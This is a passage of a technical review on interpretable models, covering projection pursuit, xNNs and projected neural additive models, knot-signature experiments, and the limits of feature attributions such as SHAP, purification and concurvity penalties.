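Friedman and Stuetzle tried this on the product x1·x2, using 200 noisy points from the square where both features run from −1 to 1. No curve of a single feature explains any of the product's variance, because the product averages zero when either feature is fixed. A curve of x1 + x2 can explain 73% of it. The method found a first projection with weights of 0.71 and 0.70, and a second with weights of nearly equal size and opposite signs. Both curves were parabolas, and a third term fell below the threshold. The fitted model was therefore the formula that writes x1·x2 as a difference of two squares.

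Some projections are easy to interpret. In data on air pollution in San Jose, the main projection was roughly temperature minus wind speed, both standardised. The amount of dust and other particles was constant for low values of this projection and rose linearly for higher ones, so hot, still days were the most polluted. Projections often have no such meaning. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2010), the fitted models are difficult to interpret, though they may predict well.

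Friedman and Stuetzle expected the method to have trouble with functions that vary equally strongly in all directions, because each term varies in only one. Zhao and Atkeson later showed that it works better on functions that change slowly with angle around the origin than on functions whose ups and downs cancel out locally. A round hill varies in every direction but belongs to the first group, so varying in every direction is not a problem in itself.

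Zhao and Atkeson also noted that projection pursuit is similar to a perceptron with one hidden layer. The main difference is that a perceptron uses the same fixed curve for every projection. Hwang, Li and colleagues found in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling* that the two took about equally long to train, but that projection pursuit gave more compact models.

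### Explainable neural networks

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, turned the design into a network that gradient descent can train all at once. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo and note that banking regulators require a model's behaviour to agree with business knowledge. The first layer of their network, the xNN, computes the projections. A small network with one input and one output then learns each curve, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the curves. Penalties on the projection weights and the output weights push unnecessary ones to zero. If each projection contains only one feature, the xNN becomes an additive network, which *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020) describes as a special case of the xNN.

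In one test, the target was

0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2² + 0.5·x3·x4 + 0.3·x5²

plus noise, with a sixth feature that had no effect. Of the 20 available curves, the trained network used five. Two of them were parabolas that together represented x3·x4. The mean squared error was 0.0028, and noise alone accounts for 0.0025.

Vaughan and colleagues show the effect of a single feature by varying it while holding all the others at their average of zero. The resulting plots for x3 and x4 are flat, although the product of these two features accounts for more of the target's variance than the x2² term does. A reader has to look at the projections and their curves to notice the interaction.

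A second test used e^x1·sin(x2), which is not a finite sum of curves of projections. The network approximated it well with two curves, one a function of −0.43·x1 + 0.33·x2 and the other a function of 0.46·x1 + 0.34·x2. These curves describe the trained model exactly, but they do not show that the data came from an exponential times a sine. Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that a user cannot know whether a fitted xNN has recovered the process behind the data or only approximates it.

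### The universality proof

Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, analyse a projected neural additive model (PNAM), which some of them had introduced in 2025. For N features and M projections it computes

f(x) = c + ζ1·f1(z1) + … + ζM·fM(zM), where z_i = T_i1·x1 + … + T_iN·xN.

Each f_i is a small network, and training adjusts the networks, the constant c, the output weights ζ_i and the matrix T of projection weights.

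This is the xNN formula in different notation, although the paper cites neither the xNN nor projection pursuit. Diaconis and Shahshahani proved in 1984 that sums of this form are universal, and Vaughan and colleagues had already cited their proof, but the paper says that a universality proof was missing for this class of models. Universality also follows from the 1989 theorems, because a perceptron with one hidden layer is a PNAM in which each f_i is a single neuron. The new proof is more explicit about which projections to use and how many are enough.

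Suppose the target is continuous on a closed, bounded region and the tolerance is ε. The proof has three steps:

1. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial is within ε/2 of the target everywhere. Let P be its degree.
2. This polynomial is exactly equal to a sum of one-variable polynomials of M projections.
3. A small network can approximate each of these M curves to within ε/(2M), so replacing them all adds at most ε/2 to the error.

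Step 2 is the hard part. For two features, it uses P + 1 projections x1 + c·x2, each with a different number c. By the Vandermonde argument for powers of weighted sums, every polynomial of degree up to P is a weighted sum of powers of these projections. The same projections work for all these polynomials, and only the curves applied to them differ.

That makes it possible to add a third feature. Sort the polynomial by powers of x3:

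F0(x1, x2) + F1(x1, x2)·x3 + F2(x1, x2)·x3² + …

Each F is a sum of curves of the same P + 1 projections z = x1 + c·x2. The terms containing any one z add up to a polynomial in z and x3, which needs at most P + 1 projections of the form z + c′·x3, by the two-feature result. There are P + 1 different z, so three features need at most (P + 1)² projections. Each further feature multiplies this bound by P + 1, so N features need at most (P + 1)^(N−1).

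For a quadratic polynomial in 17 features, this bound is 3^16, or about 43 million. A different argument in the paper gives 171, but no such quadratic needs more than 17 projections, because rotating the axes removes all the cross terms and leaves one curve per axis. Those 17 axes depend on the polynomial, while the projections in the proof have to work for every polynomial of the same degree. A trained model can adapt its projections to the target, so it may need far fewer than the proof uses.

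### The rate and its price

The number of projections also determines how fast the error falls. By Jackson's theorem, a classical result, if the target has s continuous derivatives, some polynomial of degree P has an error of at most a constant times P^(−s). With M = (P + 1)^(N−1) projections, P is roughly M^(1/(N−1)), and therefore

largest error ≤ C·M^(−s/(N−1)).

Halving this bound takes 2^((N−1)/s) times as many projections. With s = 2, that is twice as many for three features and 256 times as many for 17. Reducing the bound tenfold for 17 features takes 100 million times as many.

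Maiorov showed in 1999 that this rate is the best possible when sums of curves applied to projections approximate general functions of this smoothness. Phan and colleagues also calculate that the total number of parameters grows as ε^(−N/s), as it does for perceptrons. Learned projections therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality only if the target varies mainly in a few directions.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training finds a good model. Phan and colleagues trained several models on 96 samples from a simulation of a cracking solid, with three input features. A PNAM with three projections can represent everything a NAM with the same small networks can, since each projection can copy one feature. Yet the PNAM's average test error was three times the NAM's (0.00033 versus 0.00011). With 32 projections, the error fell to 0.000065, slightly below a perceptron's.

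### Penalties that make the projections readable

Phan and colleagues use five penalties to keep the model simple. Two limit the networks' weights and the curves' outputs. Two more penalize the sums of the absolute values of the entries of T and of the output weights ζ_i, which drives unnecessary entries and weights towards zero.

The fifth pulls T towards a diagonal matrix, in which each projection contains a single feature and the PNAM is a NAM. It uses the singular value decomposition T = Q1·Σ·Q2ᵀ, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The penalty is

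√(2·(M − tr Q1)) + √(2·(N − tr Q2)),

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. It is zero if both rotations leave everything in place. The model should then mix features only where this lowers the prediction error by more than it raises the penalty.

The decomposition is not unique, so the penalty depends on the convention used. Software usually lists the stretches from largest to smallest, which gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2 a penalty of 4, although it mixes no features. But the exact form of the penalty seems to matter little. A simpler alternative, which is zero for the projections x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, gave the same accuracy in the main experiment.

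After training, Phan and colleagues rank the features by the average absolute value of each feature's column in T. This ranking depends on how the model happens to represent the target. For example, they give the exact formula

x1·x2 = (x1 + x2/4)² − (x1 − x2/4)².

The column for x1 averages 1 and the column for x2 averages 1/4, although both features play the same role in the product. The penalty on the curves' outputs counteracts this imbalance, because equal weights represent the same product with smaller outputs. Phan and colleagues describe the ranking as an empirical proxy for importance, which can be unstable or wrong without the penalty.

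### Predicting the signature of knots

The main experiment uses a dataset of 243,746 mathematical knots, or closed loops in space, that a team mostly from Google DeepMind assembled. Each knot has 17 geometric invariants, quantities that stay the same when the knot is deformed without being cut. The task is to predict another invariant, the signature, which takes 14 even values in these data.

The table gives the results when the models treat the 14 values as separate classes. The paper's parameter counts are rough estimates, some several times too high, so the counts here come from the layer sizes.

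| Model | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's perceptron | about 190,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN with one hidden node | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Perceptron of Phan and colleagues | about 3,700 | 95.8% |
| NAM | about 45,000 | 92.4% |
| PNAM, 8 projections | about 22,000 | 93.6% |
| PNAM, 17 projections | about 46,000 | 95.0% |
| PNAM, 64 projections | about 170,000 | 95.9% |

The KAN is about a hundred times smaller than the smallest PNAM, so its lower accuracy does not show that KANs are worse at this task. The first two rows come from the paper by Liu and colleagues, where the KAN beat DeepMind's far larger perceptron. Phan and colleagues found that DeepMind's code stopped training after a single evaluation without improvement, which probably left that perceptron undertrained. Their perceptron is about 50 times smaller than DeepMind's and 18 points more accurate.

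Learning the projections was essential. With 17 random projections held fixed during training, accuracy was 88.8%, below the NAM's 92.4%. The best PNAM is only 3.5 points more accurate than the NAM, however, and uses nearly four times as many parameters.

The gap is much larger when the models predict the signature as a single number. The NAM then scores 65.0%, a PNAM with eight projections and no penalties 91.5%, and the perceptron 94.7%. One likely reason is that an additive classifier can express some interactions. For positive features, x1·x2 > c is equivalent to log x1 + log x2 > log c, so a sum of curves can determine whether a product exceeds a threshold, even though it cannot approximate the product. Penalties also reduce accuracy more here, lowering the PNAM's score to 85.5% at a strength of 0.001 and to 69.9% at 0.01.

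### How well the ranking works

In the classification task, the real part of the meridional translation ranked first and the longitudinal translation second in all ten runs. The imaginary part of the meridional translation ranked third in seven. Earlier studies of the dataset had identified the same three quantities, which describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Keeping only their columns in the model with eight projections lowered its accuracy by about 15 points, to 78.1%, so the model also uses other features.

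Several checks support this ranking. Removing the top feature reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 30.9%, while removing the bottom three made no measurable difference. Ranking the features by how much accuracy fell when each one's values were shuffled gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The ranking was less reliable when the models predicted a single number. In four of ten runs, it ranked a feature called the torsion degree second. Using the top two features in those runs gave an accuracy of 54.9%, no better than the 55.7% from the top feature alone. Phan and colleagues recommend checking whether each added feature improves accuracy, rather than relying on the ranking alone.

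### Turning the curves into formulas

Each curve depends on a single number, so finding a formula for it is much easier than finding one for the whole function. For each curve, Phan and colleagues run a genetic algorithm for one minute, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate formulas. They then add the formulas to get an explicit expression for the signature.

The best of these expressions used three features and 34 constants and was 81.4% accurate. On the same test set, a formula that Liu and colleagues had derived from KANs scored 79.3% with seven constants. DeepMind's handmade formula scored 74.5%:

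signature ≈ λ·a / (2·(a² + b²)),

where λ is the longitudinal translation and a and b are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation. A mathematician can see from this formula how the three quantities combine. The PNAM's expression nests sines and polynomials of weighted sums and does not reveal the ratio. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that sums of this kind cannot represent division compactly, and recommend other methods for discovering exact laws.

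### What a single prediction no longer shows

Phan and colleagues also concede that, unlike a NAM, a PNAM does not show what a single feature contributes to a single prediction. For the product x1·x2 at (0.9, 0.1), the formula with two squares gives 0.25 for x1 + x2 and −0.16 for x1 − x2. These terms add up to the correct output of 0.09, but neither is the contribution of x1 or x2 alone. As in a KAN, one can still calculate the gradient from the slopes of the curves, which here give 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for x1 and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for x2.

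## 2018–2026: Whether attributions read from the form can be trusted

Models that show what each feature contributes can still mislead, because different formulas can describe the same model and different models can fit the same data about equally well. A curve that is an exact part of a model's formula can therefore give the wrong idea of what the model does or what is in the data.

### Networks that compute their own coefficients

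A linear model is easy to read because every feature has one coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the coefficients but let them change from input to input. Their self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x).

Each h_i(x) measures how strongly the input shows a concept, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and a neural network computes the coefficient θ_i(x). In the simplest version, the concepts are the features themselves.

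Attributions read from the coefficients are uninformative if the coefficients are unrestricted. If one concept is the constant 1, its coefficient can be any ordinary network while all the other coefficients are zero. The form is then universal, but it attributes every output to the constant. Even without a constant, the coefficients are arbitrary. For x1·x2, the coefficient pairs (x2, 0), (0, x1) and (101·x2, −100·x1) all give the right output everywhere, but at (0.9, 0.1) x1's contribution is 0.09, 0 and 9.09 respectively.

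Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola respond by penalizing the difference between the coefficients θ(x) and the model's gradient, so that the coefficients describe how the output changes when the input changes slightly. When the concepts are the input features, the penalty is the length of the vector ∇f(x) − θ(x), multiplied by a strength λ.

The penalty conflicts with universality. The gradient of x1·x2 is (x2, x1), but using these as coefficients gives 2·x1·x2, twice the correct output. Without a constant concept, the penalty is zero everywhere only if the output is proportional to distance from the origin along every ray, and the product grows with the square of that distance. The coefficients closest to the gradient that still give the product are x2³/(x1² + x2²) and x1³/(x1² + x2²). At (0.9, 0.1), x1 gets a credit of 0.001 and x2 gets 0.089. The split is now unique, but it is hard to see why x2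 should get nearly all the credit for a product of two features.

The penalty lowered accuracy on the MNIST digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the highest strength tested. The explanations also changed much less between similar inputs than those of several post hoc methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested whether the coefficients reflect true importance, by setting one coefficient to zero and measuring the drop in the predicted probability. This is a weak test, because removing a term changes the sum by exactly that term, so even an arbitrary split of the sum would tend to score well.

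The penalty also does not protect the concepts themselves. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, slightly altered an image of a 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9 but its concept values resembled those of a 2. Across the test images, an altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of a different digit than the values of two unaltered images of the same digit were to each other. The attack also worked on a network that classifies digits by their distances to 15 learned example images. That network's coefficients are constants, so they are perfectly stable, but an altered 2 was closest to an example of a 0 while the network still labelled it 2.

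### Moving an effect between a curve and a heat map

Models with a fixed set of curves and heat maps have a similar ambiguity. For any number c,

x1·x2 = −c² + c·x1 + c·x2 + (x1 − c)·(x2 − c).

A GA2M can use c·x1 and c·x2 as its curves and the last term as its heat map. The curve for x1 rises when c = 1, is flat when c = 0 and falls when c = −1, but the predictions are identical. Centring every term to average zero is enough for an additive model with independent features, but it does not help here because the slope of the curve is still c.

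Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve this by allowing an interaction term to contain only what the curves cannot express. The functional ANOVA is a way of splitting a function into single-feature effects, pairwise effects and so on. It requires every row and every column of a heat map to average zero, weighted by how common each combination of values is. The purification algorithm enforces this by moving averages:

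1. Subtract each row's average from the heat map and add it to the curve of the feature that is constant along that row.
2. Do the same for each column, and repeat until all the averages are zero.
3. Move the average of each curve into the constant s0.

Suppose the model stores x1·x2 entirely in the heat map, and the two features are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. For a fixed x1, the heat map averages x1/2. Moving this average to the curve for x1 leaves x1·(x2 − 1/2) in the heat map. For a fixed x2, this remainder averages (x2 − 1/2)/2, and moving that average to the curve for x2 leaves (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2). After centring, the curves are x1/2 − 1/4 and x2/2 − 1/4, the same as those from backfitting.

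The purified curve depends on the data as well as the model. If the features are independent and x2 has average m2, the curve for x1 has slope m2. With the same model, x1 appears to have a strong effect in a hospital where x2 averages 0.9 and a weak one where x2 averages 0.1. If x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its average is zero and the curve for x1 is flat. Each curve correctly describes the average effect of x1 in its own population, so a reader needs to know which population that is.

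The choice of weights matters in practice because the true distribution is unknown. Lengerich and colleagues compared uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of both. On COMPAS, a dataset of defendants and whether they reoffended, the strength of the single-feature effects varied noticeably with the weights. On California house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact. Purification changed GA2Ms less than it changed boosted trees with two splits, because a GA2M fits its curves before its heat maps. But even in a GA2M, it visibly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature with many interactions.

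### Concurvity

Purification determines the split between curves and heat maps, but the split among the curves can still be arbitrary. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) study concurvity in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*. Concurvity occurs when a non-trivial combination of curves, plus a constant, equals zero on all the data. Adding any multiple of that combination to an additive model changes the curves but not the predictions.

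Features can be uncorrelated and still have this problem. Let x1 follow a standard normal distribution and let x2 = |x1|. The two features are uncorrelated, but |x1| − x2 is always zero, so a model can fit the target x2 with x2 alone, |x1| alone or any mixture of the two. In a test on this example, the outputs of a neural additive model's two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves, multiplied by a strength λ. In the example with |x1|, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.03. On California house prices, the average correlation fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the root-mean-square error on validation data rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The curves for the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other without the penalty, and both were small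 with it.

The penalty also made feature importances more consistent across 60 training runs. But for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because the model tended to use one feature in some runs and the other in the rest. When Siems and colleagues made two features identical, the model selected one arbitrarily. At a correlation of 0.9, it usually selected the feature that had generated the data.

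A penalty of zero does not guarantee unique curves either. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the target is x1. Let f1(x1) equal 1/4 when x1 < 1/2 and 3/4 otherwise, and let f2(x2) = x2 − f1(x2). The curves add up to the target exactly, and their outputs are uncorrelated, so the penalty is zero. A reader would see a jump in one curve and a sawtooth in the other, although the target is a straight line.

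### Equally accurate models that disagree

The fitting method can change the curves as much as the data can. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared additive models on ten datasets and found that the most accurate ones had similar accuracy but different curves. On COMPAS, a spline model showed a strong effect of race and a sharp rise in risk with length of stay, while a model that favours flat curves showed no effect of length of stay.

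To examine one difference more closely, they trained two versions of the EBM. The standard version boosts the features in rotation, and the greedy version always boosts the feature that reduces the error most. The two versions had overall losses of 0.586 and 0.589 on COMPAS. The standard version showed a clear effect of race, while the greedy version showed almost none, probably because it expressed the same pattern through correlated features. Someone auditing the greedy version could conclude that race plays no role in the data.

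The greedy version was also less accurate for some small groups. On census income data, its loss was 5% higher than the standard version's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On COMPAS, its loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, so that figure is weak evidence.

Additive models can help people find errors in data, but this too depends on the fitting method. In the intensive-care records, the EBM showed the artificial dip in risk at a blood-oxygenation value of 332. The spline smoothed it away, which distorted the curve between 300 and 600 and made the risk there look too low. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models for this reason. However, in a July 2026 audit of several ways to fit additive models, Di Cecco found that the methods that converged agreed on the shape functions.

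Rankings of features have a more basic problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose one good model relies more on x1 and another equally good model relies more on x2. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features tied.

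The proof takes four lines, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models occur. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. The theorem applies to models of any form, so it also covers rankings read from additive curves or from the projection weights of Phan and colleagues.

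These studies judge interpretability by properties of the models. Siems and colleagues measure how correlated the curves are and how much importances vary across runs, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mainly measure stability and the effect of removing terms. Such measures can expose a misleading explanation, but they do not show whether the curves help people predict the model's output or find its mistakes.

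### Shapley values of readable models

SHAP, the post hoc method that Wang and colleagues applied to CFNN, gives exactly the right curves for an additive model. Its attributions, called Shapley values, average the change in the expected prediction when a feature becomes known. The interventional version takes the values of the unknown features from random data points, regardless of the known features. In an additive model, knowing x_j then always changes the expected prediction by s_j(x_j) minus the average of s_j, so the Shapley value is the centred shape function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this holds however strongly the features depend on each other.

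The observational version instead draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones. Suppose the model is f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. Knowing x2 then reveals x1, so each feature receives half the credit even though the model never uses x2. Unlike the interventional version, which describes the model, the observational version mixes in patterns from the data.

Interactions spoil the match with curves. For x1·x2 at (0.9, 0.1), with both features independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected prediction is 0.25 when neither feature is known, 0.45 when only x1 is known, 0.05 when only x2 is known and 0.09 when both are. Averaged over the two possible orders, the Shapley values are

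x1: ½·(0.45 − 0.25) + ½·(0.09 − 0.05) = 0.12,

x2: ½·(0.05 − 0.25) + ½·(0.09 − 0.45) = −0.28.

In the purified model, the curves contribute 0.20 and −0.20, and the heat map contributes −0.16. Each Shapley value is the feature's own contribution plus half of the interaction. The same x1 therefore receives different Shapley values depending on x2, so a plot of these values against x1 is usually a cloud of points instead of a curve.

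Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which also assign numbers to groups of up to n features. With n = 2, the explanation of x1·x2 lists the effects of the two features, 0.20 and −0.20, separately from their interaction, −0.16. Explanations of order n recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. If n is the total number of features, they decompose any function completely, but often into far too many terms to read. A post hoc explanation of a complicated model is therefore no simpler than the model, unless it merges the interactions into fewer numbers.

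When features are correlated, the two standard ways of splitting a function give different attributions. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 equally often, and they are equal in 80% of cases. For the product x1·x2, purification with the observed frequencies assigns x1 = 1 a contribution of +0.25, while the interventional split assigns it +0.10. Each split is unique under its own rules, and its terms add up to the correct output.

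A full split takes a lot of computation because it has so many terms, but Di Cecco's corner sum summarises it with much less. A feature's corner sum, averaged over the second data point, equals the sum of all interaction terms containing that feature in the interventional split. For x1·x2 at (0.9, 0.1), with independent, evenly spread features, this average is −0.16. Penalising the corner sums during training therefore also brings ordinary SHAP values closer to true shape functions.

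### An impossibility theorem

A feature's contribution can be correct but useless for predicting how the model's output changes when the feature changes. Suppose a model has one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the model f = x outputs 0.5, which is also its average output, so the contribution of x is 0. The contribution is also 0 for f = 1 − x, which falls as x increases, and for f = 0.5, which stays constant.

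Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline. It is linear if, for an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong.)

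Under two assumptions, a feature's attribution is no better than guessing for deciding between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, such as whether its output rises or falls as the feature moves within a given distance of its current value. The assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood and that the family of models can continue either behaviour beyond it with linear pieces. Any rule based on the attribution then has a guaranteed rate of correct detections no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms.

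The proof bends the function outside the neighbourhood, which changes its average over the baseline, and hence the attribution, without changing anything nearby. One can raise or lower the average until a rising model and a falling model have exactly the same attribution, so the attribution cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid such constructions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

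The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient ignores the baseline. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient is a perfect test of sensitivity. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that, if the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features with over 90% reliability and no false alarms.

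### Which readable forms escape it

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near one input determines their behaviour everywhere. It does apply to an additive model's contributions at a single input, which are the same numbers that SHAP gives. The rising, falling and flat models above are all additive. A reader can avoid this limitation only by reading the whole curve for x_j, which shows exactly what happens when x_j moves any distance and the other features stay the same. The plot must be fine enough to show narrow dips, which is why Bassan and colleagues check curves with a verifier.

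To see how a GA2M's prediction changes with x1, a reader has to add the curve for x1 to one slice of each heat map that involves x1, taken at the current values of the other features. The slope of this sum does not depend on how the model splits the effect between curves and heat maps. For x1·x2, the curve has slope c and the slice has slope x2 − c, so the total slope is x2 for any c. Purification therefore matters for describing a feature's average effect, but not for predicting how one patient's risk would change.

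Attributions read from the form of a monotone network can be trusted only for the direction of an effect, which the form guarantees. The network can still be flat near one input and steep near another, so its form does not show whether a particular change affects the output.

Continued-fraction networks with full ladders, KANs and projected additive models can approximate any continuous function, including those on which complete and linear attributions fail. SHAP values are therefore no more reliable for these models than for an ordinary network. However, the continuant formula and the slopes of a KAN's curves give exact gradients, which are enough for small changes to the features. For larger changes, a person can plot the output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, but the plot holds only for those fixed values, and the same can be done with any black box.
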